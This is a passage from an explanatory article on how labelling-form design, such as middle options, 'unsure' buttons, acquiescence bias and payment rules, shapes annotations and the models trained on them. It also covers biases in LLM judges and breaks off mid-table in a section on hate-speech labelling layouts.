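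Precise wording doesn't solve the whole problem, though. "Average" is a substantive judgment, yet in Pew Research Center's Australian experiment, the number of "average" ratings for Chinese films, music and television fell by about a third when the form offered "not sure". Nearly all the Australians answered online, so they couldn't volunteer a "don't know" to an interviewer.

### Embarrassment or lack of effort

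Sturgis and colleagues predicted that hidden don't knows would be most common among people who follow politics. They reasoned that these people feel they ought to have an opinion about the Commission, and can choose "neither" to avoid admitting they don't. If hidden don't knows came from satisficing, they should instead be most common among people who care little about the topic.

*Middle Alternatives Revisited* tests this by comparing hidden don't knows with people who said "don't know" outright. On the Commission, 46% of the hidden group were fairly or very interested in politics, against 30% of the open group. On GM foods, 36% of the hidden group and 24% of the open group were interested in science. The gap on nanotechnology was smaller and could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper found a similar pattern for education. Among people with no opinion, the odds of hiding that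 fact were roughly two to three times as high for graduates as for people with no qualifications.

If annotators behave the same way, those who label claims in their own field may be the most reluctant to admit they don't know an answer. A developer who hires experts to reduce abstentions could end up with more disguised ones.

### What happens without a middle option

Removing the middle option would stop people from using it to avoid committing to an answer, but it would also force people with a real middle view to pick a side. Survey researchers call the result a forced directional answer.

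In *Neither agree nor disagree*, Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024) gave 1,606 Americans the same personality statements twice, once with a middle option and once without. When the middle option was missing, more than 90% of the people who had chosen it moved to plain "agree" or "disagree" rather than to the "strongly" options. On scales where most people leaned one way, such as confidence in one's own abilities, these new answers leaned that way too. Perhaps those people had a slight leaning all along, or perhaps they had none and gave the usual answer. In either case, a developer can't assume that forced answers split evenly between agreement and disagreement.

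Kankaraš and Capecchi conclude that most people use the middle option properly, because neutral people should move to the nearest answer when that option is removed. However, people with no opinion also tend to choose mild answers, as they did when Pew asked about Narendra Modi, so this test can't distinguish the two groups. The conclusion is still plausible for personality statements, since most people know more about themselves than about nanotechnology. It looked weakest for statements about honesty and treating others well, where some people apparently chose the middle to avoid admitting something embarrassing.

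Other evidence favours keeping the middle option. Across six telephone surveys, Wang and Krosnick found that removing it made the data worse for some types of question, including those with "about equally" in the middle. Removing it never improved the data for questions whose answers range from none of a quality to a lot of it. Sturgis and colleagues would also keep a middle option, but they doubt that "neither" is the right name for it.

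### Whether people in the middle belong there

An American study seems to contradict the British one. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, asked people whether they approved of how George W. Bush was handling his job, disapproved, or neither, and then asked those who said "neither" whether they leaned towards one side. If they had been hiding real opinions to save effort, recording their leanings should have made the data more informative.

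The researchers measured this by checking how well the answers predicted related views, such as how much the government should spend on the military. Counting the leanings did not improve the predictions in any of their four surveys, and in one it made them significantly worse. They concluded that people who placed themselves at the midpoint "belonged there".

The two studies asked different follow-up questions, which could detect different things:

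| Why the person chose "neither" | Likely answer to Malhotra and colleagues | Likely answer to Sturgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a middle view | Doesn't lean either way | Opinion right in the middle |
| Leans slightly but saved effort | Leans to one side | No answer fits well |
| Has no opinion | Doesn't lean either way | No opinion |

Malhotra and colleagues' follow-up question identified people who leaned toward one side, but it grouped people with no opinion with neutral people. The British follow-up question separated those two groups but offered no answer option for people who leaned. Someone with a faint leaning might well have chosen "I don't really have an opinion", so the British figures for hidden "don't knows" may be somewhat too high.

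The topics also matter. Far more Americans would have had an opinion about their president in 2006 than Britons had about nanotechnology in 2008. Sturgis and colleagues call their three questions "limiting cases" and expect fewer hidden don't knows on familiar issues. The two results are therefore compatible, since most people who choose the middle answer may not favor either side, and on obscure topics most of them may also have no opinion.

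Sturgis and colleagues also had no outside measure, such as a related opinion that the answers should predict, to test whether recoding made their data more accurate. The American finding may not hold for every question, because Wang and Krosnick later found a marginally significant benefit from following up on "neither good nor bad" answers.

### Adding "don't know" to a scale with a middle

Sturgis and colleagues tested whether the British respondents chose the middle answer in place of "don't know" only because the card didn't show that option. In October 2008 they surveyed 2,084 new people and showed "don't know" to half of them. On the Commission, showing it raised "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but the share choosing "neither" hardly changed (25% and 24%). On GM foods, "don't know" stayed at 22% and "neither" fell from 28% to 25%.

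The researchers concluded that the option had no effect on hidden don't knows. Across the two questions, hidden don't knows made up about 20% of all answers without the option and 17.5% with it. The margin of error on that difference is more than 3 points either way, so the option could have removed as many as a quarter of them without the experiment detecting it.

A larger Swedish experiment did find an effect. Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales*, asked 9,056 members of an online panel about two proposals and offered some of them a "don't know" option. They asked those who chose the midpoint to explain why in their own words. The researchers counted mixed feelings and a wish to keep things as they were as genuine middle positions, but not reasons such as lack of knowledge or interest.

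One of the proposals was to increase the number of wolves in Sweden. Multiplying the share of people in the middle by the share who gave each kind of reason produces these estimates:

| Share of all answers about wolves | Without "don't know" | With "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle answer | 41% | 33% |
| – for genuine middle reasons only | 11% | 12% |
| – for other reasons only | 25% | 18% |
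| – for mixed or unclear reasons | 5% | 4% |

If the people who explained their answers were typical, the "don't know" option removed almost none of the genuine middle answers and nearly three in ten of those given for other reasons. More than half of the remaining middle answers still did not reflect a middle view. On the second proposal, to raise unemployment benefits, the share of people choosing the middle answer fell only from 22% to 20%, and the share of those people who gave only genuine middle reasons rose from 35% to 46%.

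The Swedes may have used the option more readily because they answered online, with no interviewer to embarrass them, although the topics and wording also differed from the British ones. Still, some people seem to prefer choosing "neither" to openly admitting they have no opinion. Nadler and colleagues gave one group a scale with "neither" in the middle and another group a scale followed by "no opinion". On every item, more people chose "neither" than "no opinion". When the researchers asked participants what a midpoint means, the most common answers included "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure", "neutral" and "equal/both".

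In a second Swedish survey, Lindgren and colleagues also asked people who had not chosen the middle answer to explain their choice. According to preliminary coding, 48% of people who chose the middle answer on the wolf question mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with 40% when the form offered "don't know". No more than 4% of people who called the proposal good or bad did so. People who have just taken a side have a reason not to admit ignorance, so the true difference may be smaller.

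### Asking annotators what "neither" meant

On a true/false form, "neither" can mean that the claim is neither true nor false, as with "Long live Cleopatra!", or that the annotator can't choose either label. The longer label "neither true nor false" describes only the claim. An annotator who doesn't know whether Ptolemy XII was Cleopatra's father would be wrong to use it, because that claim is true. The longer label should therefore attract fewer hidden don't knows, but judging by the Australians who rated Chinese television "average", it would still attract some. A separate "don't know" button would help, though adding one in Sweden removed only a minority of the misplaced answers.

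Developers could also follow the British example and ask a second question whenever an annotator chooses "neither". The annotator could then choose "I don't know", "the evidence doesn't settle it", "the wording is unclear" or "this isn't a claim", which cover the four reasons for abstaining that an annotator can report. Adding "probably true" and "probably false" would identify annotators who leaned one way but avoided the effort of deciding. The British follow-up couldn't identify people who did this.

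In the thousand-claim example, this would add 280 questions. If annotators answered them accurately, the developers could keep the 200 correct "neither" labels and send the other 80 claims to someone more knowledgeable or less tired.

The people in the British survey were asked the follow-up question only once, but annotators would soon learn that "neither" leads to more work, which would give them a reason to guess. Developers could remove that incentive by asking a second question after every label, such as how sure the annotator is. Following up on a random sample of "neither" labels would cost less. A sample of 100 would show what share of "neither" labels were given for each reason, to within about 10 percentage points, but not the reason for each label outside the sample.

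The follow-up also lets annotators hide their ignorance by blaming the wording of a claim they know nothing about. Developers can check for this by mixing in clearly worded claims with known answers. An annotator who often calls those claims unclear is probably hiding "don't know" answers.

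## The pull towards "true" when people judge claims

An "unsure" button and a follow-up question help only when annotators realise that they can't tell. Others will still choose "true" or "false" on weak grounds, and acquiescence, the habit of agreeing whatever the content, pushes their labels towards "true". Researchers can't detect this from a single label, so they show a claim to one randomly chosen group and its reverse to another.

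Suppose 100 annotators judge "Ptolemy XII was Cleopatra's father" and another 100 judge "Ptolemy XII was not Cleopatra's father". In each group, 60 people know the answer and the other 40 guess, choosing "true" 60% of the time.

| Statement shown | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy XII was Cleopatra's father | 84 | 16 |
| Ptolemy XII was not Cleopatra's father | 24 | 76 |

Each person should accept exactly one of the two statements, so without acquiescence the two "true" shares would add up to 100%. Here 84% accepted the claim and 24% accepted its reverse, which adds up to 108%. If acquiescence raised both shares equally, it added 4 points to each, and 80% would have accepted the claim without it.

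Only 60% of these people know the answer, though. The other 20 points are lucky guesses, which the correction doesn't remove because it only makes the guesses split evenly. If a form has a "not sure" option, the two "true" shares can add up to less than 100% even when people lean towards "true", so researchers compare the share who accept the claim with the share who reject its reverse.

### Measured belief in rumours and conspiracies

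In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) made this comparison for 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. Many of the questions came from earlier research on rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. Each person saw a random mix of original and reversed statements. On 52 of the 53 questions, the belief looked more common when people could express it by agreeing.

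| Claim | Accepted the claim | Rejected its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director alerted Congress to new Clinton emails on 28 October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Donald Trump refused to say at the third debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| Ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The first two events happened, so the bias also affects judgments of true claims. Nearly two thirds of people were right about the FBI director when "true" was the correct answer, but fewer than a quarter were right when it was "false".

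Acquiescence distorts estimates of rare beliefs most. If 5% of people believe a conspiracy theory and another 20% guess, choosing "true" 60% of the time, 17% will appear to believe it. Such inflation could be common in published research. Of the 28 articles Hill and Roberts found that asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement, 27 used an agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false format. Averaging the results for a claim and its reverse would lower the estimate in this example only to 15%, because most of the excess comes from guessing itself rather than from the tendency to guess "true".

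The largest gap on a rumour, 43 points, came from asking people in China whether Barack Obama was born abroad. Hill and Roberts suggest that the bias was larger in China because many of the rumours were about the United States and unfamiliar to Chinese respondents. The one question with a gap in the opposite direction, about government planning of the 9/11 attacks, may have had a badly worded reverse. Poor wording can't explain the overall pattern, since the average bias was slightly larger on the 35 questions with an unambiguous reverse (8.9 points) than on the others (7.3 points). Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the bias.

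The size of the bias depends heavily on who is answering. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated one of the American surveys in August 2025. The average gap between the two wordings was 15 points in the original survey. In the repeat, it was 12 points on the same online platform and 5 on a panel with a better record for quality. On the original platform, people who said they had postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce most. An error in the education data had hidden this pattern until Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected it. The better panel didn't show the pattern, so Cruz and colleagues attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. The pattern was weaker among people who passed every attention check, but it didn't disappear.

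These gaps also help to judge the assumption in the thousand-claims example that stuck annotators say "true" 60% of the time. A gap of 5 points would appear if a quarter of people guessed and 60% of their guesses were "true", which seems plausible. It would also appear if only a tenth guessed and 75% of their guesses were "true". The gap alone can't show which is right, so developers would need to measure how often their annotators say "true" about claims they can't know.

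### Asking for the answer directly

Survey researchers can also use item-specific questions, which don't present a statement that people can simply agree with. For example, they can ask people to rate their health from "excellent" to "bad" instead of asking whether they agree that their health is excellent.

In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) compared the two formats in the European Social Survey. People answered questions on the same subject in two formats, about an hour apart. From the correlations among the answers, the researchers estimated the quality of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's opinions. The rest comes from random error or from the format. These are the averages across 14 countries for three questions about doctors:

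| Subject | Item-specific | Agree/disagree, "usually" | Agree/disagree, "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Discussing treatment with patients | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Keeping the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The item-specific format did far better on two questions but worse than one of the agree/disagree versions on the third. Saris and colleagues suspect that people couldn't answer that question because they don't know what doctors keep from them. People who don't know an answer can't give it in any format, so a form that asks for the answer directly still needs an option to abstain.

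Another of their experiments comes closer to true/false labelling. People in ten countries rated how true certain statements about their jobs were, on a scale from "not at all true" to "very true". The average quality was about 0.6, compared with 0.8 for item-specific questions with the same number of answer options, but nearly all of the difference came from random error. The estimated effect of the format was close to zero for both versions, so the experiment supports item-specific questions but doesn't show that acquiescence was the problem.

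*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) disputes the advantage of direct questions. It used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study to compare them with agree-disagree statements on political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics. The direct questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. The results may differ because the researchers meant different things by validity. Saris and colleagues estimated how far answers were free of format effects, while the 2015 paper checked whether answers were related to other measures as expected. Acquiescence could raise the number of people who agree without much changing how people rank relative to one another. This would have little effect on the correlations a political scientist looks for, but it would matter to a developer because a classifier learns the frequencies of its labels.

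### Why "don't know" doesn't remove the lean

McClendon (1991), in *Acquiescence and Recency Response-Order Effects in Interview Surveys*, analyzed a telephone survey about lawyers, self-esteem and anomia (a sense of social disconnection and futility). He found extensive acquiescence, and very little evidence that explicitly offering "don't know" reduced it. If people acquiesced only when they knew they had no answer, that option should have largely solved the problem.

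The annotators judging Ptolemy XII show how this can happen. Suppose the form now offers "unsure", and 20 of the 40 people who don't know the answer choose it. If those 20 would otherwise have split evenly, they take away 10 "true" and 10 "false" labels:

| Labels from the 40 who don't know | "True" | "False" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 24 | 16 | – |
| "Unsure" offered | 14 | 6 | 20 |

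The form now collects half as many guesses, but "true" still leads "false" by 8, so the share of guesses that are "true" has risen from 60% to 70%. People who realise they don't know now choose "don't know", while those who find the claim plausible still guess. Someone who reads that Ptolemy XII was Cleopatra's father may think of a reason to believe it, such as the Greek name, and never feel unsure.

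Surveys with a "not sure" option fit this account. Cruz and colleagues report that in the original American survey, about 45% of people with no education beyond high school chose "not sure", compared with 32% of those who reported a postgraduate degree. Even with so many abstentions, the wording of the claims made a 15-point difference on average. When Cruz and colleagues randomly offered or omitted "not sure" in their own surveys, results from the better panel suggested that wording mattered most when the option was present. This is possibly because "not sure" mainly attracts people who would otherwise have answered "false", since both answers let them avoid endorsing the claim. If so, adding the option would reduce guessing but strengthen the lean towards "true".

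### Checking values proposed by an AI

Annotators often check labels that a model has already suggested, because checking is faster than labeling from scratch. They then have to accept or reject an answer, so acquiescence can again bias them towards accepting it. They may also accept it because they trust the model.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 annotators on Prolific and gave each one ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure for a particular year and category of emissions appeared above each table, attributed to "the AI" and followed by the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Annotators could choose only "correct" or "incorrect".

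The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the annotators had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Half saw three correct figures at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy put them in the top 10%. Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

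Neither the bonus nor the opening figures made a meaningful difference. Requiring a correction led annotators to reject fewer figures and accept more wrong ones, as expected if they were avoiding extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy didn't fall. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without, a difference that disappeared after controlling for annotators' characteristics.

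The kind of error mattered much more. Annotators caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to notice the error. On difficult tables, people also made errors in the other direction. Only 21% of annotators accepted a correct figure in another table that required specialist knowledge, so the 31% may not reflect a strong pull towards "correct".

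Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators completed a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Annotators who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. A developer who recruits without asking about attitudes may therefore get annotators who trust suggestions too readily.

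The experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused, because no group worked without them. It also can't separate acquiescence from trust in AI, because no one answered the reverse question, "Is this incorrect?" Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group rejects. Rejecting a figure would then take no more work than accepting it.

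### Whether models lean towards "yes" or "no"

Developers also use language models as annotators, calling them judges when they grade another model's output. A model doesn't get tired or worry about being polite, but it can still favour one answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. This suggests that they favoured the word itself, because a model inclined to disagree would have switched to "yes" when the question was reversed. By contrast, *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reported that model judges usually accepted correct outputs but often failed to reject wrong ones.

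More recent research on judges mostly finds leniency. *OSReward* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Most accepted nearly everything, including failures, though a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was strict. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common error for every judge and accounted for two thirds of all errors. A model may say "yes" simply because it missed an unfinished step, so this leniency need not conflict with a preference for the word "no" in Braun's questions.

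The prompt can also make a judge lean towards "yes". Developers often include a few labelled examples in the prompt before asking for a verdict. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples with mostly "yes" labels raised one judge's acceptance rate to 86% on one set of questions about videos (29.5 points above the human consensus) and 83% on another (19.5 points above). Examples with mostly "no" labels left it within 1.5 points of the consensus. Only one set of examples had mostly "yes" labels, so something else about that set could have contributed.

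Developers can correct an overall acceptance rate if they know how often the judge errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the calculation. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The judge then accepts a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

which rearranges to

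θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. It accepts 60% of all answers when half are correct, and 84% when 90% are correct. This lenient judge therefore overstates the accuracy of the weaker model and understates that of the stronger one. Correcting the estimate requires a sample with known answers to measure q₁ and q₀, and it fails if the judge accepts everything, because the verdicts then contain no information. The correction also applies only to the overall accuracy estimate, so a developer who trains on the individual labels still trains on the judge's mistakes.

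### Balanced claims, direct questions and reasons

Collecting more labels per claim doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. If five people guess independently and each says "true" 60% of the time, the majority label will be "true" 68% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* found the same weakness in panels of model judges, where ordinary voting didn't catch enough wrong outputs.

Balancing claims with their negations works better. In the thousand-claim example, developers could negate 100 of the 200 undeterminable claims before showing them to annotators, then reverse the labels on those 100. Annotators would still choose "true" 60% of the time, so the 100 claims shown in their original form would get 60 "true" labels. The negated claims would add 40 more, because when an annotator marks "Cleopatra was not left-handed" as false, the original claim is labeled "true". The 200 claims would then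 have 100 labels of each kind, and a model that treats them alike would learn a probability of 0.5 for "true" instead of 0.6. But the labels would still be guesses, so balancing doesn't replace a "neither" option.

The reversal has to be exact, which is hard for some claims. Someone who thinks that doctors discuss treatment with patients about half the time can reject both "usually" and "rarely". Negated sentences are also harder to read, which leads to more mistakes. The calculation also assumes that acquiescence is equally strong for both wordings, which Hill and Roberts did not test. Hill and Roberts recommend reporting the results for each wording separately as well as combined. With a model annotator, developers can easily submit every claim both ways and set aside those whose two verdicts conflict. Developers should also balance the labels on any examples in the prompt.

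Another option is to show annotators the claim and its reverse side by side and ask which is more likely to be true. The American National Election Studies use this format for misinformation, followed by a question about confidence, and Cruz and colleagues prefer it in most cases. Its drawback is that the order of the options can affect the answers. In McClendon's telephone survey, people who had to choose between two views tended to pick the one they heard last. On a screen, people more often favour the option they see first. Developers can randomise the order to stop this from skewing the totals.

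Asking for a value avoids the problem of agreement more completely. An annotator asked "Who was Cleopatra's father?" has no claim to accept, and if she doesn't know, she is unlikely to guess "Ptolemy XII". The developers can then compare her answer with the claim. For the emissions tables, annotators would find the figure themselves before seeing the AI's. This would lose much of the time saved by suggested labels, so it may be worth doing only for a sample. Asking for a value also helps less when there are few possible answers. Annotators asked "Which hand did Cleopatra write with?" may still guess, probably "right", unless the form includes "nobody knows".

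Requiring a reason might make annotators notice that they have no grounds for a label, though none of these experiments tested this. Developers who try it should ask for a reason after every answer, including "unsure", so that no label takes less work than the others.

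## Labelling tasks that let annotators say "unsure"

If a developer pays for 1,000 answers and annotators mark 150 of them "unsure" because they can't judge the claim, the developer has 850 labels and may have to buy more. The "unsure" option is worth offering if it improves the remaining labels enough to make up for the missing ones. That depends partly on how much the annotators know and partly on whether the way they are paid gives them a reason to be candid.

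### When "unsure" saves money

Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, worked out when an "unsure" option is worth offering. In their model, a developer asks many people the same question with two possible answers, pays each person the same whether or not they give a label, and takes a majority vote. The average probability that a person is right is μ, which must be above a half. Without an "unsure" option, the number of people needed for a reliable majority is roughly proportional to 1/(2μ − 1)².

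Now suppose that only people who are right with probability T or more give a label, and everyone else says "unsure". If η is the share of people who reach the threshold, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/((2T − 1)²η). Each label is more accurate, but the developer has to pay 1/η people to get one. The option saves money when

1/((2T − 1)²η) < 1/(2μ − 1)², which rearranges to η > ((2μ − 1)/(2T − 1))².

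If people are right 60% of the time on average and the threshold is 80%, η must be above (0.2/0.6)², or one person in nine. These expressions keep only the main terms of upper bounds, but a direct calculation gives a similar answer. The table assumes that everyone above the threshold is exactly 80% accurate, and shows how many people a developer would have to pay, on average, for a majority label that is right at least 95% of the time.

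| Form | People who give a label | People paid |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 67 | 67 |
| "Unsure" offered, 25% reach the threshold | 7 | 28 |
| "Unsure" offered, 10% reach the threshold | 7 | 70 |

The "unsure" option helps most when a few annotators know the answer and the rest are close to guessing. It helps much less when the annotators are accurate. If they are right 90% of the time on average and the threshold is 95%, nearly four in five would have to reach that threshold before the option saved anything.

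The formula assumes that annotators know how accurate they are, but real annotators decide whether to answer by how confident they feel. Ding and Zhou therefore assume that confidence and accuracy rise together, and they add a short test on questions with known answers to remove the weakest annotators. They tried the method only on simulated annotators, who were right 52% of the time on average. The "unsure" option beat ordinary voting, and by more when the annotators' abilities varied more. However, a crowd that is barely better than chance is close to the best case for this option.

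The model also assumes that all questions are equally hard, so it leaves out much of the value of an "unsure" option for labelling claims. For example, no number of votes will settle whether Cleopatra was left-handed. If the first five annotators all answer "unsure", the developer can stop paying for labels on that claim, but if they had to guess, she might buy another ten.

### A payment rule that discourages guessing

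If "unsure" pays as much as a label, annotators can choose it every time. Ding and Zhou suggest paying T for "unsure", 1 for a label that matches the majority and 0 for any other label. Someone whose confidence is above T then expects to earn more by answering. But this rule pays people to predict what other annotators will say. If annotators who are stuck tend to choose "true", one who knows this can expect "true" to match the majority more often than not.

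Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, avoid that problem by hiding some questions with known answers among the others and paying a bonus that depends only on those. (This is a different Zhou.) Let G be the number of hidden questions, B the largest bonus and C the number of hidden questions that the annotator gets right. If she gets none of them wrong, she earns

B × T^G × (1/T)^C,

and if she gets even one wrong, she earns no bonus. Each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, and each skipped question leaves it unchanged. With three hidden questions, a largest bonus of 80 cents and a threshold of 75%, the rule pays as follows:

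| Result on the three hidden questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 60 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 45 cents |
| All skipped | 34 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

Answering a question multiplies an annotator's expected bonus by p/T, where p is her confidence in the answer and T is the confidence threshold, while skipping leaves the bonus unchanged. With T set at 0.75, she should answer if she is 90% confident, because that multiplies her expected bonus by 1.2, and skip if she is 60% confident, because answering would multiply it by 0.8. Shah and Zhou illustrate the rule with a threshold of one half, which makes the bonus double with each correct answer. That threshold would be useless on a true/false form, because everyone is at least 50% confident in one of the two answers.

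A simpler, additive rule pays for each question separately, with a full share for a correct answer, T times that share for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. Honest annotators do best by skipping the same questions under either rule, but careless ones earn more under the additive rule. Someone who answers three hidden true/false questions at random expects 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the multiplicative one. Shah and Zhou prove that their multiplicative rule is the only one that makes honest skipping the best strategy and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong.

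They also prove that no payment rule can do this while paying the minimum to people who skip everything. Someone who knows none of the answers would then have nothing to lose by guessing. A project that offers "unsure" but pays nothing for it therefore defeats much of the option's purpose.

The theory treats each annotator's confidence as fixed, but developers often want her to raise it by looking things up. Under the 75% rule, skipping everything earns 34 cents for almost no work. An annotator who could get all three hidden questions right by searching would earn another 46 cents, but she can't tell which questions count, so she would have to search for the ordinary ones too and decide whether the extra money is worth the effort. People who dislike risk may also skip questions they are 80% or 90% sure of, because one mistake cancels the whole bonus.

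Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, from recognising images to transcribing speech, with 35 workers per task for each payment scheme. At a similar cost, workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted than workers who had to answer everything and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. That comparison favours skipping, because workers probably left out the hardest questions. A fairer comparison used the majority vote of several workers and counted errors over all the questions in the five multiple-choice tasks. With skipping, the error rate was lower in most cases, often by half or more.

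The experiment changed the form and the payment together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The workers also saw the payment rule only briefly, and Shah and Zhou didn't expect them to understand it fully. The results support combining the two changes, but they don't show that adding an "unsure" button to an ordinary pay-per-item task would have the same effect.

### From "unsure" to a soft label

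Developers can use "unsure" answers to set training targets. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* turns them into soft labels, which give each class a probability instead of naming one class. Annotators recruited on Prolific looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About half the images were ordinary handwritten digits, and the rest came from a program that blends two digits into one ambiguous shape. Each image got about six sets of answers.

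The researchers counted each "yes" as 1, each "unsure" as 0.5 and each "no" as 0. They then scaled each annotator's numbers to add up to 1 and averaged them across annotators. This is how the calculation would go for an image that looks like a 7 but might be a 1:

| Annotator's answers | Probability of 1 | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to 7, "unsure" about 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "Yes" to 7, "no" to the rest | 0 | 1 |
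| "Unsure" about 7, "no" to the rest | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The third annotator wasn't sure of anything, but scaling turns her answers into a certain 7. An "unsure" affects the soft label only when the annotator considers at least two digits possible, in which case it divides the probability between them. If the same method were applied to true and false, and six annotators were unsure about both answers, "Cleopatra was left-handed" would get a probability of 0.5. That is better than the 0.6 a model learned from guesses in the thousand-claim example. But three confident votes for "true" and three for "false" would also produce 0.5, so the model couldn't learn the difference between a disputed claim and one that nobody can judge. A separate "neither" class would preserve that difference.

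The researchers trained three small neural networks on each of three kinds of label: the original labels, the annotators' majority choice, and the soft labels. They then tested the networks against the new annotations. The results below are for LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, on images where the annotators' answers differed. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of h log(h/m), where h is the probability in the annotators' soft label and m is the model's. It is zero when the two distributions match. If annotators split evenly between two digits and the model gives them 99% and 1%, the distance is about 1.6.

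| Training labels | Accuracy, handwritten | Accuracy, blended | Distance, handwritten | Distance, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 56.3% | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| Annotators' majority | 73.7% | 60.7% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft | 76.6% | 65.1% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Soft labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points over majority labels made from the same answers, so the gain didn't come from correcting wrong labels. They also cut the distance by roughly half or more. On images where annotators agreed, soft labels raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points but hardly changed the distance.

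The researchers call the smaller distance better calibration. Calibration usually means that a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, whereas this measure compares the model with the annotators. A classifier learns how often each label occurs, so one trained on the annotators' doubts ought to reproduce them. This is useful if the annotators hesitate for good reasons, but the model would match misplaced doubts just as closely.

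It is also unclear how much the "unsure" option contributed, because every annotator had it. Disagreement among people who could answer only "yes" or "no" would have produced soft labels too. The researchers also trained a second set of models on labels that counted "unsure" the same as "yes". For LeNet, accuracy on the disputed images changed by less than a point, and the distances were nearly identical. The weight given to "unsure" therefore mattered little, but this comparison can't show what would have happened without that option.

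### Whether "unsure" invites less effort

The digit study cites Eckman and colleagues for its claim that "unsure" doesn't encourage satisficing, and they rely on two studies from 2022. In one, Jacob Beck and others offered "don't know" to half of their annotators. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In the other, Bassignana and Plank asked annotators to flag uncertain cases while marking relationships between things named in a text. The annotators used the flag more in some genres than in others, and a model also had more trouble with those genres.

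Neither finding is a test of satisficing. Even if every answer in the 3% was lazy, the developers lost few labels, but an option used so rarely could hardly have changed the distribution. Low use might also mean that annotators who couldn't tell kept guessing, which is another way to avoid work. Bassignana and Plank's result suggests that the flags reflected difficulty, but satisficing theory also predicts more shortcuts on hard material.

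The same objection applies to the digit study's data. On average, 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit in a handwritten image, compared with 42% for a blended one. People evidently responded to the images, but that doesn't show whether they examined the hard ones carefully before giving up. Giving up saved them little effort, because they had to answer for all ten digits and "unsure" took as many clicks as "no", whereas an annotator using a true/false form can finish a claim with one click on "unsure".

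Household surveys provide better evidence. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues found that people abstained more as an interview went on, and Eckman and colleagues expect that bored or tired annotators may give more "don't know" answers over time. On Prolific, where many annotators work, use of the option reached 15% in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, far above 3%, though those questions asked for opinions. The claim that "unsure" doesn't encourage satisficing is plausible for the digit form, but nobody has established it for labelling in general.

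Eckman and colleagues suggest reminding annotators who often choose "don't know" that the task is important. This could make a lazy annotator try harder, but an annotator who is honestly unsure might take it as a request to guess. Developers could limit that risk by sending the reminder only to people who often abstain on claims that most others label correctly.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

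*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether the design of a labelling form affects the models trained on its labels. The researchers recruited 917 Americans on Prolific to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly gave each person one of five layouts. Three people labelled every tweet in each layout. The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a language model often adapted to classify text, on the labels from each layout and tested every copy on the pooled labels from all five.

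| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels and "neither" on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
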